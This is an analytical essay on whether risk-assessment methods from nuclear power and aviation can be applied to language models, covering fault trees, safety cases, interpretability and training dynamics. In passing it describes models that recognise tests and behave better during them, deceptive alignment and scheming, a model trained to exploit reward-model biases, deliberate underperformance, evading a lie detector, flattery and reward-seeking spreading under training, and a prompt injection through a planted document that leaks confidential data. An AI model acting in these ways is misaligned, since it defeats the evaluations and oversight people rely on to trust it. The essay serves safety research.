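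In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the European Union's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. A draft that EASA (2026) released for comment in June extends the agency's guidance to the harder cases of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and operations with no person present. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) stressed that introducing AI cannot lower safety expectations.

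The FAA has started with individual applications. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe one from Collins Aerospace, a small network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Collins chose it partly because it is a level D function, whose failure would have only minor effects. The company documented the network's design, training data and test results, and the FAA agreed on how this evidence could satisfy the existing rules. The approval shows that a regulator can certify a network for a level D function, which is much easier than showing that a network fails less than once in a billion hours.

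*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) recommends new standards and certification processes specific to AI. It also examines run-time assurance, in which a monitor watches the network during flight and a backup takes over if necessary. If the monitor is simple enough to be free of faults, Littlewood and Rushby's argument can apply, with the network as channel A. Engineers would then have to specify dangerous conditions precisely enough for a simple program to recognise them in time, but they would not have to prove that the network is right.

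## Which conditions of the method a trained neural network fails to meet

Fault trees, event trees and load-and-strength calculations depend on conditions that hold at least roughly in a power station, so they are easy to overlook there. A large language model, which generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or word fragment, meets few of them. The gap may be one of degree, which more data or effort of a familiar kind would narrow, or one of kind, which they would not.

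| Condition | What engineers have | Gap for a large language model |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiable parts | Pumps, valves and relays, each with a stated function | Kind |
| Parts that behave the same alone and in the system | Bench tests, and service records from other machines | Kind |
| Known causal links | Piping diagrams and the physics of flow and stress | Degree |
| Independence, or measurable dependence | Physical separation, and records of shared failures | Degree |
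| A bounded operating envelope | Flight manuals and design limits | Degree for narrow uses, kind for general ones |
| A nearly complete list of failure modes | Decades of failure reports | Degree, but large |
| Behaviour that does not change under test | Equipment that cannot recognise a test | Kind |

### Parts and connections

An engineer has to know what a valve is for to define its failure to open as a basic event in a fault tree. Anyone with a copy of a neural network can locate its neurons and weights, but training did not give them stated functions, so no weight has a correct value to compare it with. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) contrasts this with a power grid, where analysts can draw the generators, lines and transformers and combine their failure rates. Developers already know the weights exactly, so measuring them more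 precisely would not help. Interpretability researchers are trying to find functional parts in networks after training.

A pump's failure rate on a test bench is a reasonable guide to its failure rate in a plant. Engineers could also test a neuron on its own, but they would find no failures, because it does the same arithmetic every time and never wears out. A fault tree built from neuron failures would therefore give the model a failure probability of zero, even though the model can give harmful answers when every neuron computes correctly.

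Causal links are in some ways easier to study in a neural network than in a reactor. Developers know every connection in the network, and they can record every intermediate value, change one, and run the same input again. Nuclear engineers cannot rerun the Three Mile Island accident with the relief valve closed. But network developers lack a description short enough to reason with. They cannot tell from a list of billions of multiplications which inputs will produce a dangerous answer. This gap is a matter of degree, because all the information is available and better tools could condense it.

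### Shared weaknesses

Copies of an AI model share its faults, as with any software, but dependence between the steps of an accident or attack troubles risk analysts more. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, an AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at evading detection. Most current risk models still treat such abilities as independent. Correcting this takes a lot of data because any two quantities might be related, and five quantities form ten pairs while ten form 45.

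Wrongly assuming that steps are independent can produce a large error. Suppose an attack has five steps and an AI system has a 30% chance of managing each one. If the steps are independent, the whole attack succeeds about once in 400 attempts. If one underlying ability decides all five, the attack succeeds 30% of the time, over 120 times as often. Developers can measure this dependence by testing a model on all five steps, provided successes are common enough to count. When successes are rare, developers face the same obstacle that Butler and Finelli described for rare joint failures of software.

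### Unlimited uses and unlisted failures

A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word fragments has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible inputs of 100 fragments. A large number of possible inputs did not prevent proofs about the collision-avoidance networks, because engineers could state which inputs mattered and what a wrong answer was. A company that uses a language model only to sort invoices can partly specify both, but the developer of a general assistant can't, because users decide what the assistant is for.

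Some users also look for failures on purpose, and a failure probability per use means little when an attacker chooses the inputs. If one phrasing in a million gets past a safeguard, an ordinary user will almost never come across it, but an attacker who has a computer try ten million phrasings can expect to find about ten.

The weights of most AI products stay fixed between updates, but updates are frequent, and a model's behaviour can also change with its input text or the tools its users connect to it. An analysis can therefore be out of date within months. Wisakanto and colleagues compare modelling modern AI to modelling a control system whose logic could rewrite itself during operation, which overstates the problem for most products.

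No industry has a complete list of failure modes, but nuclear engineers can see discoveries slowing down, as when the NRC reported ten years without a new component failure mode. With language models, each new ability brings new ways to cause harm. Wisakanto and colleagues separate hazards of incompetence, where the system fails at something people want, from hazards of competence, where it succeeds at something they don't want. A model that writes excellent phishing emails is working well, so a search for malfunctions would miss the hazard. Language models can also give wrong answers that look like right ones, and then nobody records a failure.

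### Tests that the model can recognise

A pump cannot recognise a test and perform better during it, but a machine with software sometimes can. Volkswagen sold diesel cars deliberately programmed to recognise emissions tests and fully clean the exhaust only during them. A language model may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* lists this "evaluation awareness" among its concerns about test results.

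Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests without misbehaving. By the rule of three, it misbehaves in less than 0.1% of cases. But if it recognised 99% of the tests and behaved well for that reason, only 30 tests were informative, and the upper limit rises to about 10%. If it recognised all of them, the results give no upper limit. Running more tests of the same kind doesn't solve this, and the testers may not know how many the model recognised. Any method that looks only at outputs has this limitation, though evidence from inside the network might reveal when a model has recognised a test.

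### Risk assessment without a parts list

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models under the European Union's AI Act commits signatories with the most advanced models to "systemic risk modelling" and "systemic risk estimation". The Code calls for state-of-the-art methods but, as *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* points out, does not define them, and experts have not agreed on which methods qualify.

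Wisakanto and colleagues offer one of the most detailed proposals, with a spreadsheet to guide assessors. Since they cannot list a network's parts, they list what they call aspects of the AI system. These fall into four categories: its capabilities, its specialist knowledge, its affordances (such as access to the internet), and the areas of life it could affect. Assessors imagine each aspect at the highest level plausible for the system, with everything else unchanged, and look for harms that would become possible, whether from competence or incompetence. In a deeper assessment, they also look for pairs of aspects that are more dangerous together.

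They then trace a pathway from the aspect to the harm, working forwards as in an event tree and backwards as in a fault tree. In one example, an assistant can add outside documents to its reference library. An attacker plants a document with hidden instructions. The assistant stores it, retrieves it later while answering a routine question, follows the instructions, and sends confidential data to the attacker.

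Next, the assessors estimate how likely each step is, given the steps before it. If testers got past a safety filter in 30% of attempts, the assessors use that rate as evidence for one step and adjust it for differences between the test and real use. They place the result in a band, usually a factor of ten wide. Six severity levels run from at least one death to at least 500 million, with equivalents for financial and other damage. A table converts likelihood and severity into a risk level from 0 to 9. Team members make separate estimates, compare their reasons where the estimates differ widely, and keep the highest estimate that the discussion doesn't rule out.

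Broad bands avoid precision that nobody can support, but the uncertainty grows quickly along a pathway. If three steps each have a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, the whole pathway has a probability between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. The summary also reports the highest risk level among the scenarios instead of adding up their risks. Fifty separate scenarios that each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing the same harm make it about 5% likely, yet the headline level would be the same as for one of them, although a separate table shows how many scenarios fall into each band. The likelihood scale has no band between 1 in 100 million and 1 in a trillion, so it can't represent a figure like aviation's 1 in a billion.

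Wisakanto and colleagues don't claim to have solved these problems. They prefer "a mediocre answer to the right question" to an excellent answer to the wrong one, and they accept that different assessors may reach different results. Their method is a good way to organise a search for dangers and to expose the assumptions behind an estimate, but it doesn't explain how the network works. Assessors judge from the outside how likely the network is to have a dangerous ability or to misbehave, whereas a nuclear engineer would calculate such a probability from the parts of the system.

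### What the risk modellers found missing

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* draws on a workshop with 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance. They focused on catastrophic misuse, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, and on some forms of loss of control.

They conclude that the total risk calculated from any such model is in effect a lower bound, because analysts can study only a small selection of scenarios. A lower bound can show that a system is too dangerous, or help to compare two protective measures. Showing that a system is safe enough requires an upper bound, because a low total may only mean that the analysts left out the worst scenarios.

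The participants also doubted that more detailed models would be better. Each extra step needs another probability, and when the evidence is poor, the added detail can make a result look more accurate than it is. Standard capability tests are of limited help because they mainly show whether an AI model can do something and provide little evidence of how often people would use that ability to cause harm. Modellers fill the gap with expert judgement, but few people know both AI and, say, biological weapons well. Some modellers have tried using language models as simulated experts, which is cheap but circular when the subject is the danger from language models.

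Nobody can check the final figures against outcomes, since the catastrophes have not happened and records of near misses are poor. The participants suggested checking single links in the risk model instead. In an uplift study, for example, researchers give novice hackers a challenge, measure how much an AI model helps them, and compare the result with the figure in the risk model. Aircraft engineers similarly test a joint before a wing, but the risk model has no later test that corresponds to loading the whole wing. The participants also pointed to NASA's confidential system for reporting aviation incidents. A similar system for AI could provide reports of precursors, like those the NRC gets from plant operators.

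They expected analysts to need several models of the same risk. Two models may give different estimates of the expected damage but the same answer about which protective measure reduces it most. Nuclear regulators similarly trust PRA more for comparisons than for absolute figures.

### A one-in-eight chance of losing control

A risk model from June 2026 has a result that looks precise even though the evidence is weak. Its estimate of the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070 is 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. The model is a bowtie, which joins a fault tree for the causes of an event to an event tree for its consequences.

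The left side shows six threats, each with two or three barriers that might stop it. One threat is deceptive alignment, in which an AI system only pretends to share its developers' goals. The modellers' central estimate for this threat is 20%. They assume that training the system to accept correction fails 60% of the time, monitoring 50% and other alignment techniques 45%. Multiplying the four figures gives 2.7%, and adding the results for all six threats gives about 12.4%. The simulation's median is slightly higher because some input ranges extend further upwards than downwards.

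The modellers took these inputs from surveys, books and reports, not from counts of failures. For many of the barriers, they admit in their notes that the figure appears in no source and that they inferred it. For the failure of containment, they drew partly on role-playing games in which one person tries to persuade another to release an imaginary AI from confinement. Agreement with expert estimates, which the modellers point out, gives their result only weak support because the inputs came from such estimates.

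The interval is narrow because the simulation drew each of the 23 inputs on the left side independently, so values that were too high tended to cancel values that were too low. If every input is at the bottom of its range, the result is about 4%, and if every input is at the top, it is about 30%. Errors in the same direction are quite likely, because many of the inputs come from the same few sources and one barrier, alignment techniques, appears on three of the six paths. The interval also doesn't account for uncertainty about whether these are the right threats and barriers.

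The calculation treats the barriers as independent, which the modellers acknowledge may understate the risk. With the same central values but the strongest possible dependence among the barriers on each path, the total risk is 38%. The calculation also treats the threats as mutually exclusive, but the upper ends of their probability ranges add up to 128%, above the 100% limit for such events.

The right side contains a more serious mistake. The modellers report an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 10 if control is lost, and conclude that mitigation would work in most scenarios. But their formula multiplies by the probability of losing control, even though the reported figure assumes that control is already lost. Without that factor, their central values give an expected severity of about 14, which exceeds the scale because the formula adds up six consequences that can occur together.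 On the same values, loss of control would lead to the marginalisation, disempowerment or extinction of humanity about 23% of the time.

The diagram could still help people discuss which barriers exist and which might fail together. The 12.8% figure summarises the modellers' reading of other people's opinions, so it should not be compared with a core damage frequency, which engineers calculate largely from counted failures of pumps and valves.

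### The network as one box in a larger tree

An analyst can treat the whole network as a single basic event in a fault tree, as analysts already do with valves, and analyse the equipment around it in the usual way. The analyst may then not need to model the inside of the network.

Suppose a hospital lets a language model set the rate at which a pump delivers a drug, and a simple electronic limiter blocks any rate above a fixed maximum. The model chooses a dangerous rate once in 1,000 times, which testers can measure. The limiter fails once in 10,000 times, independently of the model. The result depends on what the limiter can catch:

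| Situation | Calculation | Dangerous doses per use |
|---|---|---|
| Every dangerous rate is above the maximum | 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ |
| The same, but the model always chooses a dangerous rate | 1 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁴ |
| 1% of dangerous rates are below the maximum | 10⁻³ × 10⁻², plus about 10⁻⁷ | 1.01 × 10⁻⁵ |
| A second language model replaces the limiter and misses half of the first one's errors | 10⁻³ × 0.5 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |

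In the first two situations the box is safe enough, because the limiter alone keeps dangerous doses to one in 10,000 even if nothing is known about the model. In the third, some rates are within the limit but wrong for the patient, perhaps because the patient is a child. The model then accounts for 99% of the risk, and making the limiter ten times more reliable would reduce the total by less than 1%. To show directly that such errors occur less than once in 100,000 uses, testers would need 300,000 trials without one. Running the model that often is easy, but somebody has to judge all the answers.

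This approach works when a simple device can detect every dangerous output and the network cannot influence the device. It helps much less with a general assistant, where the harm may come from bad advice or from code that looks fine. An AI agent that can write and run programs might also find a weakness in the device, and then the agent and the device would no longer fail independently.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* compares nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and finds that all five combine probabilistic estimates with fixed guarantees against unacceptable events. The limiter is a guarantee of this kind. The paper recommends the same combination for AI, but notes that strong guarantees are hard to give for opaque networks. It calls for research into designs that developers can prove safe.

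### Safety cases for AI

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can draw on a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes safety cases for the most capable AI systems and cites their use in nuclear power and aviation. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) groups the arguments a developer can make into four types: the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, safeguards would stop it, it can be trusted not to try, or, for much more powerful systems, credible AI advisers vouch for it.

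Safety engineers have objected that AI researchers borrowed the term "safety case" without much of the practice. In Britain's nuclear industry, which has used safety cases since 1965, engineers develop the case along with the plant and maintain it until the plant closes. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, find that AI developers mostly start the safety case when the model is finished, and argue that the model is safe because testers found nothing wrong. They point out that an aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that the absence of crashes in tests is only part of the evidence. They also criticise one published case for placing evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, with no argument to connect the two. Safety engineers use the term "paper safety" for a case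 written only to confirm a decision already made.

Feakins and colleagues are right that developers should start earlier, for example by filtering information about weapons out of the training data. But developers then have to train and test the model to find out what the filtering changed, whereas an aircraft designer can calculate how much a thicker spar will strengthen a wing. In Feakins and colleagues' sample safety case, the claims about filtering and monitoring have "X%" in place of a measured effect. Better organised arguments would make such gaps easier to see but wouldn't supply the missing measurements.

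*Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*, a collection of opinions on the subject, quotes AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt on a different worry, that writing safety cases could have "bad epistemic effects" on researchers because they would be trying to argue that a model is safe. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case collects evidence about risk throughout development.

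Greenblatt also doubts that companies can make a high-assurance safety case for AI that outperforms the best human experts. His example of high assurance is a total risk of human extinction, or a comparably permanent disaster, below 0.25% over the company's lifetime. If a company builds such AI within four years, he gives it less than a 20% chance of making the case. It would have to protect the model's weights from the most capable state hackers and rule out scheming, in which a model hides its real aims until it can act on them. Even if all the evidence on scheming turned out favourable, which he considers unlikely, he might still put its probability at about 3%, twelve times the target. Safeguards designed to work against a scheming model would then have to bring the risk down to the target.

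Greenblatt's percentages are judgements, much like the inputs to the bowtie. His conclusion depends on them less, because a company has to show that the risk is low and can't do so with evidence that leaves experts unsure. If 3% were really 1%, the company would still be a factor of four short. He also points out that an 80% chance that a model is safe is much easier to reach than strong evidence of safety in 80% of cases. The National Research Council drew a similar distinction for warheads.

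Greenblatt expects that companies unable to make the case would carry on anyway, because pausing long enough to fix the problem would put them behind their competitors. He therefore prefers research that could produce clear evidence of danger. His estimate could change with a breakthrough, such as reverse-engineering a whole model into algorithms that people can understand. He thinks that is possible within four years, but very unlikely.

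## What interpretability can and cannot supply

Interpretability is the study of what a neural network computes internally and how that produces its outputs. In principle, it could give developers the parts list and causal diagram that training does not provide. Researchers have found some parts and connections in current language models, which they use to investigate particular behaviours. They are much further from showing that a model contains no dangerous mechanism, which a claim of very low risk would require.

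### Dividing a network into parts

As a language model processes text, each layer turns one long list of numbers, called activations, into another. Single neurons are the obvious candidates for a network's parts, but many respond to things that seem unrelated. In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a neuron in a small network that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A common explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by using a different combination of neurons for each concept.

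A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, simpler network that tries to recover these combinations, which researchers call features. It approximates a list of activations h by adding up a few entries from a large dictionary:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ

Each d is the pattern of activations for one feature, and each z is the strength of that feature in the current text. Training pushes the SAE to match h closely while keeping almost all the z's at zero. Researchers then read the passages where a feature is strongest and give it a label, such as "Golden Gate Bridge".

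An SAE reproduces a model's activations only approximately, so some of the computation remains unexplained. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a common way to measure the gap. A researcher replaces a layer's activations with the SAE's version and measures how much worse the model predicts text. Suppose the prediction error is normally 2.0, rises to 10.0 when the researcher erases the layer's activations, and is 2.4 with the SAE's version. The SAE then removes 7.6 of the 8.0 points of added error, or 95%, but the error is still 20% higher than normal. When OpenAI's researchers ran this test on GPT-4 in 2024 with an SAE of 16 million features, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power.

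The dictionary also depends on chance. Barez and colleagues report that training the same SAE twice on the same data from different random starting points often reproduces fewer than half of the features. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to reappear, but rare ones vary, which makes the cause of a rare failure harder to find. Unstable dictionaries would matter less if they led to the same predictions, just as two analysts can draw different fault trees for one system and still get the same cut sets. Researchers would have to show this for each prediction.

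Another limitation of SAEs, discussed in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), is that they describe a network's activations but not the mechanisms that produce them. Weight decomposition works on the mechanisms directly. It writes the network's weights as a sum of simpler components, adjusted so that they add up to the original weights and each input needs as few of them as possible. Researchers can test whether an input needs a component by removing the component and checking whether the output changes. If the components add up exactly, they account for every weight, though a person may still not understand what each one does. The first studies, in 2025, mostly used toy networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew.

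Some researchers have gone back to studying neurons. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a language model with 35 billion weights. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. They had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using these descriptions, another model predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage, with 95% accuracy when the comparison was random text. When a neuron was removed, substituting activations simulated from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

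These results are impressive for parts that nobody designed, but averages can hide rare failures. A mechanism that acts on one input in a million hardly affects the average prediction error, so a simplified network could lose it and still look accurate. Tigges and colleagues give the example of a neuron that mostly responds to Colorado but has a rare second role involving tornadoes, so a description that mentioned only Colorado would be right almost every time.

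### Tracing causes

Researchers test whether a feature matters by changing it and observing the effect. They can ablate it by replacing its value with zero or an average, or steer the model by strengthening or weakening the feature. Barez and colleagues recommend three tests. Removing the feature should remove the behaviour, activating it alone should produce the behaviour, and neither should change much else. A feature can fail the first test because other features carry the same concept. Such redundancy makes a reactor's cooling safer, but in a network it could keep a harmful behaviour going after developers had removed its apparent cause.

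Circuit tracing produces a graph of how features influenced one another and the model's answer to a single prompt. To draw it, researchers replace part of the model with a more readable substitute made of features. In a 2025 study, Anthropic asked a model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the graph showed features for Texas leading to the answer "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that it worked out the state first.

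But the method often fails. Anthropic's researchers said their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their substitute model chose the same next word as the original only about half the time. Even a successful graph explains one response to one prompt, so it resembles the investigation of a single accident, whereas a fault tree has to cover every combination of failures that could lead to the accident.

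A set of similar prompts can support a somewhat more general explanation. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) describes a test in which Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 two-choice questions. When researchers added a sentence suggesting that the user would use the answer to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about what guessing would give. They traced the errors to attention, the mechanism by which a language model draws information from earlier parts of the text. Features that detect harm interacted with a refusal feature, which made the model attend less to the correct answer.

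Weakening that refusal feature raised the accuracy to 93%, recovering about 87% of the lost accuracy. Anthropic asks readers to treat the work as preliminary, but few accounts of a language model's behaviour have such a clear test. The model still answered about nine of the 129 questions incorrectly, so something else also contributed. Even if the intervention had corrected every answer, the result would show with 95% confidence only that the explanation fails for less than about 2.3% of similar questions.

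This limit applies to any explanation that researchers check by testing it on examples. Nuclear engineers avoid it by combining the failure rates of separately tested pumps and valves. Nobody has a comparable rule for combining tests of features into a failure rate for a language model.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Researchers label a feature based on the texts they have examined. If the feature responds to something else in unfamiliar texts, a monitor that relies on the label will be wrong in the situations where developers have the least experience.

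Sometimes a feature also fails to activate when it should. Barez and colleagues describe a feature for words that start with S that does not activate on the word "short", because a more specific feature for "short" activates instead. They call this absorption. A feature for deception could have similar gaps if some kinds of deception had their own features, and a test on ordinary examples might not reveal the gaps.

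In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a test that compared SAE features with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained directly on the model's activations, for detecting harmful requests. Detectors that combined several SAE features worked well on data similar to their training data but clearly worse on new kinds of data, while the linear probe remained almost perfect on both. The SAE features were therefore less reliable for this task than a classifier that explains little about how the model works.

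Other features do carry over to new conditions. An ordinary SAE produces separate results for every word fragment, which can mean millions of feature activations for one transcript. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) averaged the model's activations over a whole conversation turn before applying an SAE. In one example, a model wrongly answered 95 when asked for the highest number below 100 without a 9. The ordinary features mostly concerned arithmetic and digits, but the strongest averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

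This improvement persisted for turns 150 times longer than the average in training. A judge model preferred the averaged features 77% of the time as a complete description of a turn. But when using them to pick out the right turn from ten, it was only 74% accurate, compared with 95% for the ordinary features, because averaging loses detail. The test also covered only one way a turn can be unfamiliar, its length. Engineers had tested the Crater formula at the right speed and density for Columbia's foam, but the foam's size was outside the tested range.

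### Finding a mechanism and ruling one out

One clear example is enough to show that a model has a dangerous mechanism. Researchers can find a suspicious feature, strengthen or weaken it, and see whether the model's behaviour changes. To show that no such mechanism exists, they would have to search the whole network, including the part their method leaves unexplained, and recognise every form the mechanism could take.

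In a blind auditing game published in March 2025, Anthropic tested how well people can find a model's hidden objective. One group of researchers secretly trained a language model to do whatever it believed would be rated highly by reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. They first trained it on documents describing 52 supposed biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases but held back a few. The model exploited the held-back biases too, which is evidence that it had learned the general objective and not just the specific behaviors it was trained on.

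Four other teams then investigated the model without knowing any of this. After a period of open-ended investigation, they received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its root cause. The three teams with access to the model's weights and a representative part of its training data identified the hidden objective, using SAEs, searches of the data and revealing prompts. The fourth team could only send the model prompts and did not find it.

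The result shows that auditors can uncover an objective they were not told about. It does not show how much interpretability contributed compared with the training data, which contained documents about the biases. With three successes in four attempts, the true success rate could also be as low as 25%. The teams knew they were in an exercise, which gave them a reason to keep looking.

Other hidden properties may be harder to find. In a later auditing game, researchers could not consistently distinguish models that deliberately underperformed on tests from models that were just weak, using either the models' answers or simple methods based on their activations. Training can also undermine a detector. If developers reward a model for passing a lie detector, the model may become more honest or learn to evade the detector, depending on how they train it.

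The reassurance a clean audit provides depends on how often audits miss something. Suppose assessors think there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden mechanism, and then an audit that never raises false alarms finds nothing. The last column below gives the number of trial audits that would all have to succeed to support each miss rate with 95% confidence.

| Share of mechanisms that audits miss | Remaining chance that the model has one | Trial audits needed |
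|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in 46 | 14 |
| 1% | 1 in 900 | 300 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 90,000 | 30,000 |
| 0.001% | 1 in 900,000 | 300,000 |

Each trial needs a model with a planted mechanism and an auditor who does not know what it is. AI agents might make thousands of such trials practical. But the planted mechanisms would have to resemble those that training produces by accident.

A safety case based on interpretability would need evidence of this kind. In 2024 Roger Grosse sketched one on Anthropic's alignment blog for future models that developers can no longer argue are incapable of causing a catastrophe. The developer would search the model's internal computation for deceptive reasoning and argue that the search would have found any that was present. Grosse presented this as a candidate, not company policy, and said that none of the sketches in his post fully dealt with the risk of sabotage.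 The weak step is the claim that the search would have found the reasoning. The blind audit supports this claim for one planted objective, but not at the miss rates in the lower half of the table.

### A released model that recognised tests

Interpretability can already help when a model detects that it is being tested, a problem that more testing cannot solve. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, Anthropic noticed that the model sometimes wrote that it was probably being tested.

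Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic looked for activation patterns that distinguished tests from realistic situations. They weakened these patterns while the model took the tests again, to make it less inclined to treat the situation as artificial. In some tests it then misbehaved somewhat more often, which suggests that part of its good behaviour had depended on recognising the test. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) uses the study as his first example and notes that simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

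This gives testers a better experiment than they could run with prompts alone. In the earlier example, the model recognised 99% of the 3,000 clean tests, so only 30 were informative. If steering always prevented the model from recognising the tests, all 3,000 would be informative, and the upper limit on the rate of misbehaviour would fall from about 10% to 0.1%.

Nobody can be sure the steering works every time. The model may represent the possibility of a test in other ways that the steering leaves intact, and changing its activations may affect its behaviour for unrelated reasons. Even without these problems, the rule of three would still limit what the tests could show.

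### Understanding a system before running it

Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2020 that developers should be able to analyse a powerful system before it is in a position to cause a catastrophe. He wanted them to determine whether it has the cognitive ability to cause human extinction and whether it might try. As with reactors, developers cannot wait to count failures. He also wanted the analysis to be affordable enough that developers would use it.

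Filan did not object to running the system during training, as long as it controlled nothing through which it could cause a catastrophe, such as an internet connection or even a computer screen watched by a person. He was suspicious of methods that require running the system with such access, but accepted that a sandbox, an isolated test environment, could be good enough if behaviour there was informative. That condition has become harder to meet. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Claude and other AI systems have carried out cyber exploits against real people and systems, and that Lindsey's team investigated an incident during cybersecurity testing by the UK's AI Security Institute.

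A common objection is that nobody can predict what a complex agent will do without running it. The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if no method can find its outcome faster than carrying out every step. The behaviour of an agent that plans over many steps may be irreducible in this sense, and it also depends on a world that nobody can model completely.

But engineers often need to know only one property of a system's behaviour. Nobody can predict a strong chess program's moves without a comparable amount of calculation, yet a programmer can prove that it never makes an illegal move if a short piece of code checks every move. The proofs about collision-avoidance networks covered infinitely many inputs without predicting any flight. The objection is more convincing for a property such as "never helps anyone cause a disaster", which depends on what people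 do with the model's outputs and which no one can write down as a check on its activations.

The leading interpretability teams have meanwhile moved away from trying to understand neural networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which Neel Nanda and seven colleagues at Google DeepMind published in December 2025, announced that their team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on the safety of advanced AI. The team chooses a measurable task that stands in for a safety goal, tries simple methods first, and judges a technique by whether it improves the result. The test with harmful requests shows why this approach is useful, because an SAE can look like progress until someone compares it with a linear probe. But measurable tasks mostly involve failures that researchers already know how to produce.

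A year later, Lindsey described a similar change at Anthropic. His team used to aim mainly to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components. The team now prioritizes work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that developers may soon learn less from a model's written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that investigators need to establish what a model was "thinking" when it did something harmful.

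These uses are closer to accident investigation and instrumentation than to risk assessment before a system enters service, but they are still valuable to a risk analyst. A monitor that reads activations could record precursors that would never appear in a model's outputs, such as the model considering a forbidden action and then deciding against it. Anthropic has trained Claude to translate its activations into plain text, which would make such records much easier to read. But a neural network writes the translation, so analysts would have to test how often it omits or invents something.

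Two of the teams best placed to produce a complete account of neural networks no longer plan around having one soon, but this change of priorities does not show that complete understanding is impossible. Tigges and colleagues still hope to study networks in terms of their own parts, and Barez and colleagues list "ambitious interpretability" as one of six active research directions. According to the University of Oxford's *Survey explores how understanding AI could help make it safer* (2026), Barez and colleagues emphasise that understanding how models work is not by itself a solution to AI safety. Mathematicians have begun to compute estimates from a network's weights without needing people to understand its features.

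### Theories of what training produces

Developers could also look for causes in the training process. Reactor operators can predict roughly how fast a vessel's steel will become brittle. A similar theory for neural networks would let developers predict which behaviors a training process makes more common, so they would know which ones to look for.

Reinforcement learning resembles natural selection, because it favours the answers that succeed. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe changes in gene frequency. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average level after one round of selection is

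change in average z = Cov(w, z) / average w

Here z is 1 for answers that have the trait and 0 for the others, w is how strongly training favours an answer, and Cov is the covariance, which is positive if training tends to favour answers with the trait.

Suppose 10% of a model's answers flatter the user. The grader ignores flattery, but flattering answers happen to be more careful, so 60% of them pass, compared with 50% of the rest. If the next round's answers resemble those that passed, the flattering share rises to 0.06/0.51, or 11.8%. After 12 rounds it is about half. Flattery spreads although nobody rewarded it, which the paper calls hitchhiking.

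The same arithmetic applies to traits that are still too rare to notice. A trait with the same advantage that appears in one answer out of a million would take about 76 rounds to reach half of all answers. A developer who knew the advantage could predict the problem long before it showed up in tests. But measuring the advantage takes many examples of the trait, so the developer might have to produce them artificially, for instance by instructing the model to show the trait.

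Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a related framework called Trait Selection Decomposition. It separates the training pressures that change how common a trait is, so researchers can measure which of them is responsible. The paper tests the framework on several training processes and models. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work in many settings. One such strategy is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader rewards and does that.

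*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy mathematical model. Training reinforces a task-specific habit only on the kind of task it helps with, but can reinforce reward-seeking on all kinds. Reward-seeking can therefore outcompete these habits even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is diverse enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more diverse the training must be, and the threshold is roughly a straight line when plotted on logarithmic scales.

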